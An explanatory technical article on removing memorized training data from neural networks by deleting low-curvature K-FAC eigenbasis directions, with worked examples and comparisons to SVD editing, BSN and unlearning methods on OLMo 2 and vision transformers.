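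Martens and Grosse also derive a formula for the error. The error is zero if the activations and gradients jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, and it can be large if they have rare, extreme values that occur together. A direction that a model uses only to recite one passage could produce such values.

Suppose again that a model has 1,000 training examples and has memorized one of them along a direction $uv^\top$. For this example, $(u\cdot g)^2$ and $(v\cdot a)^2$ are both 10, and for all the others both are zero. The example's curvature is 100, so the true average over all examples is 0.1. K-FAC averages each factor separately, which gives 0.01 twice, and multiplies the results to get 0.0001. By comparison, if both factors are 1 for every example along a shared direction, the true average and the K-FAC estimate are both 1.

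| Direction | True average curvature | K-FAC estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized, one copy | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Memorized, 20 copies | 2 | 0.04 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 |

With 20 copies of the text, the memorized direction has twice the true curvature of the shared one, but K-FAC ranks it far below. Ranking the memorized direction higher requires more than 100 copies under K-FAC, compared with more than 10 under the true average. In general, if both factors are active only on the same fraction $f$ of the examples, and equally strong on each of those, K-FAC underestimates the curvature by a factor of $1/f$.

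This is an extreme case. The estimate would be exact if every example had the same $(u\cdot g)^2$, however rare the activation. But the error makes the edit more likely to delete memorized text, including text with many duplicates, so some of the separation between memorized and shared directions could come from the approximation rather than the loss.

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced a correction called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC. It keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ with the average that K-FAC had split in two:

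$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot g)^2\,(v_j\cdot a)^2\big].$$

Computing these values takes a second pass over the data. George and colleagues prove that, for the same eigenvectors, these values minimize the total squared error in approximating the block of $F$. For a gate projection, EK-FAC has 45 million separate values, whereas K-FAC builds all its estimates from 15,104 eigenvalues.

In the table, EK-FAC would restore the true averages of 0.1 and 2. It would still take its eigenvectors from $G$ and $A$ and assume that layers are independent. The eigenvectors seem to be a good choice. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, George and colleagues found that the components of the gradient were far less correlated in this basis than in the ordinary weight coordinates.

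Merullo and colleagues rank directions by the uncorrected products of eigenvalues. Repeating their edit with EK-FAC would show how much the suppression of memorized text depends on the assumption that activations and gradients are independent.

### Collecting the statistics

To estimate $A$ and $G$ for OLMo 2, Merullo and colleagues run 20 million tokens from the model's training mixtures through the model. They record the activation $a$ that enters each gate, up and down projection at every position except the last in each sequence, which has no next token to predict. A backward pass then gives the gradient $g$ at the output of each projection. They average $aa^\top$ over these positions to estimate $A$, and $gg^\top$ to estimate $G$.

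The gate and up projections of a layer receive the same input, so they have the same $A$ and differ only in $G$. The computation takes fairly little GPU time. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project that aims to reproduce the results with the smaller OLMo 2 1B, allots about two hours on one A100 data-center GPU.

This procedure treats each position as a separate example. A sequence's gradient with respect to $W$ is the sum of $ga^\top$ over its positions, so squaring it also produces products between different positions, which the procedure leaves out. Wang and colleagues describe how K-FAC for convolutional networks similarly assumes that gradients at different places in an image are uncorrelated. For the vision transformers, Merullo and colleagues avoid the issue by recording only one position, the special token that the classifier uses for its prediction. They use 10,000 ImageNet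 training images.

All of these statistics come from MLP projections. Dixon and colleagues, who use EK-FAC to choose example texts for steering a language model's output, also leave out the attention layers. They argue that the attention projections don't form a simple stack of linear maps, as K-FAC requires, and that previous research found most factual associations in the MLP blocks. The second reason suits a study of memory, but leaving out the attention layers means the edit can't change anything they have memorized.

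### The edit

The eigenvectors of $G$ and $A$ form two bases, one for the output side of $W$ and one for the input side. Let $U_G$ and $U_A$ be the matrices with these eigenvectors as columns. The coefficients of $W$ in the new bases are

$$C = U_G^\top W U_A.$$

The weights are still unchanged at this point, because $U_G C U_A^\top$ equals $W$. The curvature mass of a pair $(u_i, v_j)$ is $\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\mu_j$, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along $u_iv_j^\top$. The total mass over all pairs is $\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)\left(\sum_j \mu_j\right)$.

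Merullo and colleagues sort the pairs by curvature mass and keep them from the top down until the kept pairs hold at least a fraction $\rho$ of the total. They set all the other coefficients to zero and transform back:

$$W' = U_G\,(C \odot M)\,U_A^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ has a 1 for each kept pair and a 0 for each deleted pair. The edited weight matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs as before.

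A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the procedure. Let

$$\lambda = (4, 1), \qquad \mu = (5, 1), \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho = 0.6.$$

The curvature masses are

$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 4 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a total of 30. The kept pairs must hold at least 18, and pair (1,1) alone holds 20. The edit therefore keeps the coefficient 0.5 and deletes 2, 1 and 3. Suppose the output eigenvectors are $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, and the input eigenvectors are the ordinary coordinate axes. In the original coordinates, the edit is then

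$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -1.2 \\ 1 & 3.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry changes sign, so the edit isn't simply a matter of setting some weights to zero.

For a given fraction $\rho$, the edit removes more directions when the eigenvalues are more unequal. Here, one pair out of four holds 60% of the mass. If all four pairs had equal mass, the same threshold would keep three of them.

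Merullo and colleagues tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three layers. For OLMo 2 7B, they chose the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25, with $\rho = 0.6$, the strongest edit in that range. For the vision transformers, they chose the up and down projections of the first and last layers, 0 and 11, with $\rho = 0.75$. They used memorized passages to help choose both the threshold and the layers, although the ranking doesn't require any.

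They also say that the edited language-model matrices keep full rank. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, since $W'$ has rank one in the worked example. A gate projection can keep full rank only if each of the 4,096 input eigenvectors, including those with the smallest eigenvalues, appears in at least one retained pair.

The smallest eigenvalues are also the least reliable. Merullo and colleagues note possible numerical instability there, which they say doesn't affect the edit but may affect other analyses. In single-precision arithmetic, rounding can change every eigenvalue of a matrix by about a ten-millionth of the largest one. If the largest is 1,000,000, that error is about 0.1, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 is mostly rounding error, and the order of eigenvectors at that level is close to arbitrary.

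This doesn't matter for the edit as long as it deletes all of these directions, because their order then makes no difference. Training with K-FAC is more sensitive to error because it divides by the curvature, so a small error can produce a huge step. Martens and Grosse therefore treat damping, which adds a positive amount to the curvature, as essential. The edit never divides by an eigenvalue, so it needs no damping. But an analysis that compared the lowest 1% of eigenvectors with the next 1% might be comparing noise.

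### Curvature alone or the estimated loss

Curvature mass doesn't depend on the coefficient $C_{ij}$. A pair with a coefficient of zero can therefore take up part of the 60%, although deleting it would change nothing. An older criterion takes the size of the coefficient into account. Deleting a coefficient moves the weights a distance $|C_{ij}|$ along $u_iv_j^\top$, where the curvature is about $\lambda_i\mu_j$, so the loss rises by about

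$$\tfrac12\,\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,C_{ij}^2.$$

The table compares the two criteria on the worked example. The estimated losses add up to 17.5, so keeping 60% of the total requires at least 10.5.

| Pair | Coefficient | Curvature mass | Estimated loss from deletion | Kept by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | Curvature mass |
| (1,2) | 2 | 4 | 8 | Estimated loss |
| (2,1) | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | Neither |
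| (2,2) | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | Estimated loss |

Ranking by curvature mass and ranking by estimated loss keep entirely different pairs. The deletions under the first add an estimated 15 to the loss, compared with 5 under the second. The disagreement is unusually large here because the coefficients are small where the curvature is high. The two rankings will be more alike if a trained network has large coefficients along its highest-curvature directions.

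Ranking by estimated loss is the obvious way to compress a model without harming it, but Merullo and colleagues want to remove memorization. A large coefficient along a flat direction, like pair (2,2), may mean that training built up a strong response for very few inputs. If models store memorized text this way, ranking by estimated loss would protect some of it, and ignoring the coefficient would be an advantage. But this is only a guess about where the large coefficients are.

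*K-FAC Memorization Suppression* aims to test the alternative. Its code can rank pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ or by $\lambda_i\mu_j|C_{ij}|^2$, and the second formula gives the same order as the estimated loss. The project's README contains no measurements of its own and no results for the second formula. Its "Expected Results" table repeats rounded figures from the original paper, in which exact recitation falls from about 98% to 3% in the 1B model and perplexity rises from about 23 to 27.

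### From pruning weights to pruning directions

The estimated loss comes from research on pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller and faster. Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed it around 1990 under the name Optimal Brain Damage. As Wang and colleagues explain, the simplest way to prune is to delete the smallest weights, but a small weight can still matter a great deal if the loss is steep along it. Near a minimum, where the gradient is about zero, setting a weight $\theta_q$ to zero raises the loss by about

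$$\tfrac12\,\theta_q^2\,H_{qq}.$$

Optimal Brain Damage deletes the weights for which this number is smallest. It uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it ignores interactions between weights.

In 1993, Babak Hassibi and colleagues published Optimal Brain Surgeon, which takes interactions into account. When it deletes one weight, it adjusts the others to compensate. The estimated loss becomes

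$$\frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Optimal Brain Surgeon is better than Optimal Brain Damage for deleting one weight at a time, but Wang and colleagues show that it can be worse for deleting several together. In their example, three weights all equal 1, and two of them are almost interchangeable, so either can compensate when the other is deleted. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one of these two and raises the loss by only 0.01, while Optimal Brain Damage deletes the third weight and raises it by 0.25. But when both methods have to delete two weights at once, Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the interchangeable pair, which raises the loss by 1.99 instead of the predicted 0.02. Optimal Brain Damage raises it by 0.76.

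Deleting many coefficients at once carries the same risk. *EigenDamage* addresses it by changing the basis before pruning. In the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis, K-FAC's approximation has no mixed terms, so the estimated losses from deleting different pairs add up and the two older methods agree. This holds only approximately in real networks. When Wang and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix of a small digit classifier, they found strong correlations between the ordinary weights and weak ones between the directions of the eigenbasis.

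*EigenDamage* is the closest precedent for Merullo and colleagues' edit, though they cite both older methods and not this one. Wang and colleagues delete whole eigenvectors instead of single pairs, which leaves a narrow bottleneck and makes the network physically smaller. They also compare estimated losses across the whole network, so the user picks one compression ratio and the method calculates how much to remove from each layer. Merullo and colleagues' threshold on curvature mass removes the same share of each weight matrix's own total, and the user has to choose which layers to edit.

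The aims differ even more. Wang and colleagues alternated between pruning and retraining to make an image classifier ten times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy. Their result shows that a classifier can stay accurate without many of the directions in this basis, at least if it is retrained, but it doesn't show that those directions held memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues don't retrain after the edit, so they can observe what the deleted directions did.

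### Removing chosen data

The K-FAC edit removes whatever the average text rarely uses, without any choice of what to forget. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use similar statistics to remove chosen data. ("Engram" is a term from neuroscience for the physical trace of a memory.) They run two sets of inputs through a model, one to forget and one to keep, and add up $aa^\top$ over each set to get the matrices $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$. The part of the weight matrix that they attribute to the data to be forgotten is

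$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger.$$

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but skips directions with no data. The method then replaces $W$ with $W - \alpha W^+$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

If an input direction $v$ is an eigenvector of both matrices, with eigenvalue $t$ in $\Sigma^+$ and $r$ in $\Sigma^-$, the edit with $\alpha = 1$ removes a share $t/(t+r)$ of the response to $v$. That share is 90% when $t = 9$ and $r = 1$, and zero when $t = 0$ and $r = 10$. If the K-FAC edit is computed on both sets of data together, it can't distinguish these two directions, because the total is 10 in each case. If the data to be kept includes other rare material, the engram method can preserve it, while the K-FAC edit would probably delete it too.

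Kwon and colleagues connect their formula to K-FAC by assuming that $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that every output direction has the same gradient strength. They justify this by saying that gradient information is unavailable after training, although Merullo and colleagues obtain gradients from a finished model by sampling labels. The assumption is harmless in practice, since the formula for $W^+$ doesn't contain $G$. It only means that the method doesn't use information about how strongly each output direction affects the loss.

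In the worked example, making $G$ uniform would change what the curvature edit keeps. With $\lambda = (1, 1)$ and $\mu = (5, 1)$, the masses are 5 and 1 in each row, so the total is 12 and the 60% threshold is 7.2. The edit would keep pairs (1,1) and (2,1), which make up the whole response to $v_1$, and delete the whole response to $v_2$. Without $G$, the edit can only keep or delete an input direction as a whole, whereas the full ranking lets it keep the direction's effect on one output and delete its effect on another.

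Kwon and colleagues tested their engram edit on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Editing every layer with the same strength lowered the exact memorization score from 1.0 to 0.007, but it also lowered general usefulness from 1.0 to 0.88. Adjusting the strength for each weight matrix gave a memorization score of 0.028 and a usefulness score of 0.93. The best of the competing methods, which train the model to forget, reached 0.095 on memorization. Several of those methods did much better on a privacy score, where the best reached 0.95 and the adjusted engram edit reached 0.65, but they required about 30 times as much computation.

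The edit was strongest in the gate projections and the attention query and key projections. Editing only these worked about as well overall as editing every layer. Merullo and colleagues also edit gate projections, but they leave attention alone. The comparison is limited because the TOFU model had learned its facts in a short period of additional training, and text memorized during the original training could be stored elsewhere.

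## What does removing low-curvature directions do to memorized text and labels?

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorized text activates the low-curvature directions of the unedited model more than other text does. They then deleted those directions and measured how much the model could still recite.

### How strongly memorized text activates each direction

For a group of weight directions $C$, they compared the response to memorized passages with the response to ordinary ("clean") text. The activation ratio is

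$$\frac{\lVert C\,x_{\text{mem}}\rVert}{\lVert C\,x_{\text{clean}}\rVert},$$

where $x_{\text{mem}}$ and $x_{\text{clean}}$ are the activations entering the weight matrix. At the MLP input of layer 22 in OLMo 2 7B, the bottom 50% of directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to clean text. The top 10% responded 26% more strongly to clean text, and the bands in between fell in the expected order.

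The pattern is orderly, but the difference is modest. Clean text activates the lower-curvature half of the directions about 81% as strongly as memorized text does, so these directions aren't specific to memorized passages.

Each K-FAC direction pairs an input eigenvector with an output eigenvector, but in this measurement Merullo and colleagues recorded only the activations along the input eigenvectors. They ordered these by the products $\lambda_i\mu_j$. For any fixed output eigenvector, that order is the order of $\mu_j$, which measures how much average text activates the input eigenvector. The bottom band therefore consists mostly of input patterns that are weak in average text. Any unusual text, including text the model has never seen, might activate these patterns more than ordinary text does.

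The separation was larger in the vision transformer trained with 10% random labels. At the last layer, the top 10% of directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean pictures as to mislabeled ones. Merullo and colleagues also trained versions with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. Higher values usually separated the bands more sharply, with a jump at around 0.3, the standard setting. A network trained with little weight decay might therefore be harder to edit.

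### Finding and scoring memorized passages

To find memorized text, they took 112-token windows from documents in Dolma, a collection of text that the OLMo developers used for training. They fed each window to the model once and checked whether its top prediction was correct for every token in the 48-token suffix. This gives the same answer as checking whether greedy decoding reproduces the suffix, because as long as every prediction so far is correct, the model's own output matches the real text and its next prediction is the same either way.

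Removing near-duplicates left 1,000 sequences for the 7B model. Half were used to choose the layers and threshold for the K-FAC edit and to train a competing method, and the other half were used for testing. The 512 historical quotations were used only for testing. Goodfire's explainer instead describes the Dolma test set as sequences that both methods had trained on. The paper's account is more detailed and probably right, but if the explainer is right, the Dolma scores are not a test on unseen passages, though the quotation scores still are.

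The competing method, BalancedSubnet (BSN), comes from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025). BSN needs a list of sequences to forget. It learns which individual MLP weights to mask so that the loss rises on those sequences and stays low on other text.

Merullo and colleagues score recitation in three ways, all based on edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the model's output into the true suffix. If a model adds one extra token but otherwise recites perfectly, the last token of the suffix no longer fits in the output. The distance is then 2, because correcting the output takes one deletion and one insertion. A position-by-position comparison would count nearly every token after the extra one as wrong.

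The strict score is the share of outputs with a distance of zero. The loose score also counts outputs whose distance is at most a quarter of the suffix length, which means up to 12 edits in a Dolma suffix and two in a quotation. The third score is the average distance divided by the suffix length, so higher values mean less recitation.

### Recitation after the edit

The table compares BSN with the K-FAC edit, which in the 7B model covers layers 23 to 25.

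| Measure | 7B unedited | 7B BSN | 7B K-FAC | 1B unedited | 1B BSN | 1B K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma, strict | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 98.46% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Dolma, loose | 100% | 11.0% | 8.8% | 99.38% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Dolma, distance | 0.002 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.761 |
| Quotations, strict | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% | 98.5% | 57.0% | 27.7% |
| Quotations, loose | 100% | 79.0% | 23.8% | 98.95% | 66.0% | 39.9% |
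| Quotations, distance | 0.001 | 0.180 | 0.625 | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.470 |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 23.59 | 22.84 | 23.19 | 25.41 | 26.53 |

Both methods nearly stop recitation of Dolma passages. On the 7B model, they differ by only about 13 sequences out of 500. The 1B model had only 650 memorized sequences, with 125 used for testing, so each test sequence accounts for 0.8 percentage points and the methods are effectively tied.

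After BSN, the 7B model still completes about 307 of the 512 quotations, compared with about 82 after the K-FAC edit. BSN's list of text to suppress contained no quotations, so the method wasn't aimed at them. The K-FAC edit carries over to memorized text that nobody identified beforehand, which is its main advantage in practice. An SVD edit, which ranks directions by size alone, did about as well as the K-FAC edit on the 7B model but less well on the 1B model's quotations.

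The advantage is smaller in the 1B model, where more than a quarter of the quotations survive. Merullo and colleagues' claim of lower perplexity than BSN holds only for the 7B model. In the 1B model, the K-FAC edit raises perplexity by 3.34, compared with 2.22 for BSN.

On the 7B model, BSN scored better than K-FAC on a second measure of side effects, nDCG@10, with 0.97 against 0.91 out of a perfect 1. This measure compares the ten most likely next tokens before and after the edit, at each position in 200,000 tokens of held-out text. Each of the edited model's ten tokens counts toward the score if it was anywhere in the original top ten, and tokens nearer the top count more.

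Under the published formula, an edited model would score 0.97 if the two lowest-ranked of its top ten tokens were new at every position, 0.94 with three new tokens, and 0.89 with four. Merullo and colleagues describe the measure as capturing the order of the tokens, but reordering the original ten does not lower the score. The score mostly measures whether the same tokens remain in the top ten.

BSN can have the better nDCG and the worse perplexity if it barely changes predictions on most text but makes them much worse on a small fraction of it. Raising perplexity from 19.04 to 23.59 adds about 0.21 to the average loss. An additional loss of 10 on 2% of the tokens would add roughly that much.

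### What the edited models write instead

The sample outputs support this explanation. After BSN, the 7B model responds to many memorized prefixes by repeating the word "measure". It sometimes does this on ordinary prompts too. Given "The opposite of up is", it answers "down" and then repeats "measure". Such gibberish shares almost no tokens with the true text, which also explains why BSN has the higher edit distance on Dolma. A high edit distance can therefore come from a broken model as well as from one that has stopped reciting memorized text.

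When the K-FAC-edited model departs from memorized text, it usually writes something plausible. It continues one prefix with "Box ID:Grant number:" instead of the memorized postal address and telephone number of a university department. Given the start of the first Harry Potter book, it inserts "London" after "Privet Drive" and then returns to the original sentence. An output like this fails a strict memorization test, but the model clearly retains much of the sentence.

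Some famous texts survive the edit completely. Both edited models continue the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, and the 7B model still recites a Bible verse about a pearl of great price. These examples fit the idea that averaging makes rare text look flat, since text with many copies should then survive. But the 7B model can no longer recite the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also very common, and just repeats "toil and trouble". These examples are too few to show whether having many copies protects a text.

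### Mislabeled pictures

When a language model stops reciting a passage after an edit to its weights, it's hard to tell whether the edit removed the memorized text or just damaged the model. Mislabeled images allow a better test because each has a correct label that was never paired with it in training.

Merullo and colleagues edited the first and last MLP blocks of the vision transformer, with these results:

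| Version | Random label on mislabeled pictures | True label on mislabeled pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the network picks the true category 66.5% of the time. Almost any sufficiently damaging edit would make it forget the random labels, but a broken network would guess among the 1,000 categories and be right about 0.1% of the time. The edited network must therefore have kept a general ability to recognize the objects, and the memorized labels must have been overriding that ability before the edit.

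The network is also about as accurate on the mislabeled pictures it once memorized as it is on new pictures. The SVD edit removed the random labels equally well but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%).

Accuracy on new pictures rises by 4.7 percentage points. The same architecture reached 77.2% when trained without random labels, so the edit recovers nearly half of the accuracy lost to label noise. Elsewhere, the paper lists the accuracy of the network trained with noise as 68.7% before the edit. If that is the correct baseline, the gain is 3.0 points, or about a third of the lost accuracy.

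Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show with a linear model why deleting memories can improve predictions. Each input in their model has $r$ features that carry information about the label and $d$ "barcode" features that are pure noise. The barcode is different for every example, so the model can use it to fit wrong labels. On a new input, the weights on the barcode just add random error. With $n$ training examples, deleting those weights after training reduces the expected squared error by

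$$\Delta R = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode features, the error falls by about 0.11 times the noise variance. With 500 barcode features, it falls by about 1.02 times.

If no labels are wrong, $\sigma^2$ is zero and there is nothing to gain from deletion. This may be why the edit helps the vision transformer but raises the perplexity of the language models. The vision transformer had learned false, random labels, which made it worse at everything else. Memorized text is mostly real text, so forgetting it doesn't correct any errors. Even with noisy labels, deletion can hurt if some of the informative features are weak, because the ranking then mixes them with the barcode features. Bernstein and colleagues find that at low noise levels it is best to delete nothing.

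### Tests by other groups

There seems to be no published replication of the edit on a language model that includes measured results. The reproduction project *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* includes no measurements and has to estimate which layers of the 1B model to edit. Merullo and colleagues tested two language models, both from the OLMo 2 family, so it isn't known whether the same settings, or even the same method, would work on a model with a different design or training recipe.

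Bernstein and colleagues ran the closest independent test, using much smaller networks. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until it had learned every label. They then computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC, and kept only the part of the weights along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

In one version, they added 500 images of random noise to the training set, each with a random label. Keeping about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real images but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff separated the two.

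In the other version, 10% of the real pictures had wrong labels, as in the vision transformer. Editing the first layer again favored correctly labeled pictures, and the edited network gave many mislabeled pictures their true label, at a rate well above chance. But the separation was only partial. In a later layer, the separation was clear when the Fisher matrix was computed from correctly labeled pictures alone, and weaker when the sample included mislabeled ones. When Bernstein and colleagues ranked directions across the whole network together, including mislabeled pictures eliminated the separation.

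This is a serious limitation for label noise, because leaving out the mislabeled pictures requires knowing which ones they are. It is probably less serious for language models, because memorized passages are likely a tiny fraction of the 20 million tokens that Merullo and colleagues used, whereas a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures were mislabeled.

The vision transformer is harder to reconcile with this result, because the edit worked even though its statistics came from ordinary training images, which presumably included mislabeled ones. One possible reason is that K-FAC underestimates curvature along directions where activations and gradients are both rare, so it may rank memorized directions lower even when the sample contains memorized examples. The difference could also arise because the edit covered only two layers, or because the two networks have very different designs.

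Bernstein and colleagues also measured which pictures contribute to the curvature along each eigenvector in the first layer. Real pictures contributed most along the steepest directions, while noise images contributed most along the flattest. But mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures contributed in the same proportion across all these directions, perhaps because a picture of a dog looks the same to the first layer whatever its label. An edit can favor correct labels even when the mislabeled pictures don't concentrate in the flat directions.

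They also targeted one picture at a time by removing the steepest directions of that picture's own Fisher matrix. Mislabeled pictures then switched to their true label more often than they kept the false one. After they removed nine directions for one picture, the network still gave 99.8% of the other mislabeled pictures their memorized labels, so those memories were mostly separate. But removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%, so these memories shared directions.

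The third experiment used small transformers. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to work out the rule and predict the next output. When training included few rules, the models first learned to infer new rules and later memorized the training ones. Keeping only the highest-curvature directions in the second block's MLP made the models worse at the memorized rules and better at new ones, closing about half the gap to their best performance earlier in training. The same edit to any other MLP or attention layer made the models worse at both.

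Three kinds of network show the effect, but only in certain layers. Merullo and colleagues needed known memorized passages to decide where to edit and how much to remove. The results on held-out passages and quotations make it unlikely that they simply fitted these settings to the test. But without memorized examples, someone would not know which layers to edit, so the method, like BSN, needs some to start from. It still suppresses far more of the quotations than BSN does, although they were not among its examples. Goodfire hopes that dataset statistics could eventually replace the examples.

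In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) compute K-FAC on a sample of behavior they want to preserve, then train the model to forget chosen material while allowing changes only along low-curvature directions. On the unlearning benchmarks TOFU and MUSE, this balanced forgetting and retention better than competing methods. The result suggests that changing these directions does little harm to other behavior. It isn't evidence that memories are already stored there, because the training determines what is written into those directions.

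### Can the memorized text come back?

The scores so far come from one prompt per passage and one way of generating text. Merullo and colleagues also ran a stress test, published by Jing Huang and colleagues in 2024, that shifts the position of the prompts. The K-FAC-edited model exactly reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens on the original prompts and 13.3 on the shifted ones. For BSN, the average rose from 4.6 to 9.8.

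Merullo and colleagues consider both methods more robust than older ones, for which Huang and colleagues found increases from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36. That is correct in absolute terms, but recitation doubled after the K-FAC edit, a larger proportional increase than after the older methods. The choice of prompt clearly still matters, although 13 tokens is far short of a full 48-token suffix.

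Greedy decoding may also hide text that the model can still produce. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests its own edits more strictly by generating 21 outputs per prefix, using greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. It counts a passage as recovered if any output is close to the original. This test might well recover a passage from a model that goes wrong at one word, as the edited 7B model does with "London".

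A model's activations may still show that it memorized a text even if it never produces that text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied MEMIT, a method that edits the weights storing a chosen association, to a small model with nine memorized prefixes. Recall fell by four orders of magnitude, but a probe, a simple classifier that detects memorized text from the model's activations, was exactly as accurate as before. The K-FAC edit must also leave some such signals in place, because it changes nothing before layer 23 and so doesn't affect the activations a memorized prefix produces up to that point.

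The most important missing test is relearning, which means training the edited model a little further to see whether the memorized text returns. Merullo and colleagues expect that it might, and they don't claim to remove memories completely. They cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model's outputs can show no sign of the unlearned material while its weights still make relearning easy.

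Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, including on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. They found the same result with models trained to forget multiplication and division.

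The K-FAC edit may hold up better than this kind of imitation, because setting coefficients to zero destroys whatever they stored. But it changes only six of the 96 MLP matrices in the 7B model. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a follow-up post by one of the researchers, argues that lasting removal requires damaging a model enough to destroy the relevant structure, and that even this doesn't guarantee it.

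Relearning doesn't always require the forgotten data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning in language models using small amounts of loosely related text. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers' accuracy on forgotten examples was around 50% after unlearning and returned to nearly 100% after training on only the other examples.

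This could be a problem for one of Goodfire's suggestions. The edit also damages useful skills such as arithmetic, so they propose training those skills back in afterward. That training might also bring back the memorized text.

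## Can singular vectors of the weights replace curvature?

An SVD edit sets the smallest singular values $\sigma_k$ in $W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ to zero and, unlike the K-FAC edit, needs no data. If it suppressed recitation as well as the K-FAC edit does, curvature would add little in practice.

Merullo and colleagues ran both edits. Their best SVD edit of the 7B model removes the smaller half of the singular values from the gate projection in layer 21. It removes only the smallest 0.5% from that layer's up and down projections, or about 20 of 4,096 in each.

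### Comparing the two edits

| Measure | SVD | K-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, Dolma, strict | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 7B, quotations, strict | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 7B, quotations, loose | 30.4% | 23.8% |
| 7B, perplexity | 22.49 | 22.84 |
| 1B, Dolma, strict | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 1B, quotations, strict | 39.6% | 27.7% |
| 1B, perplexity | 26.94 | 26.53 |
| Vision transformer, random label on mislabeled pictures | 3.5% | 3.5% |
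| Vision transformer, true label on mislabeled pictures | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Vision transformer, accuracy on new pictures | 67.8% | 71.7% |

On the 7B model, the two edits leave about 90 and 82 of the 512 quotations intact. If we treat the quotations as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.175\times 0.825}{512}+\frac{0.161\times 0.839}{512}}\approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap is only 1.4 points, well within sampling error. This formula assumes that each edit had its own sample, whereas both edits faced the same quotations, which can make a small gap more reliable. But the gap would reach conventional significance only if the two edited models gave different results on no more than about 13 quotations.

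On the loose score, the gap is 6.6 points with a standard error of 2.8. The SVD edit seems to leave more quotations almost intact than the curvature edit does, though it breaks about as many exact matches. On the 1B model, the strict gap is 11.9 points with a standard error of about 2.6, which is far too large to be chance. Curvature does improve on the SVD edit, but in the larger model the improvement on exact recitation is too small to detect.

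The two edits in these comparisons were tuned separately, and they change different layers of the 7B model. Merullo and colleagues don't describe the range of settings they searched for the SVD edit. A wider search might have closed the gap on the 1B model, or opened one on the 7B model. The comparison on the vision transformer is cleaner because both edits change the same two layers, and K-FAC does better there. The SVD edit keeps only 5% of those layers' singular values.

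The two edits also produce slightly different text. The SVD edit continues the first sentence of Harry Potter correctly, where the K-FAC edit inserts "London", but it garbles the witches' chant from *Macbeth* into "cauld well, bubbling". Merullo and colleagues note that cutting a matrix's rank can cause incoherent text that benchmarks miss, and they found two such examples among their samples. The edits were about equally robust to shifted prompts. The average exact match after the SVD edit rose from 6.3 to 12.8 tokens, nearly the same as for K-FAC.

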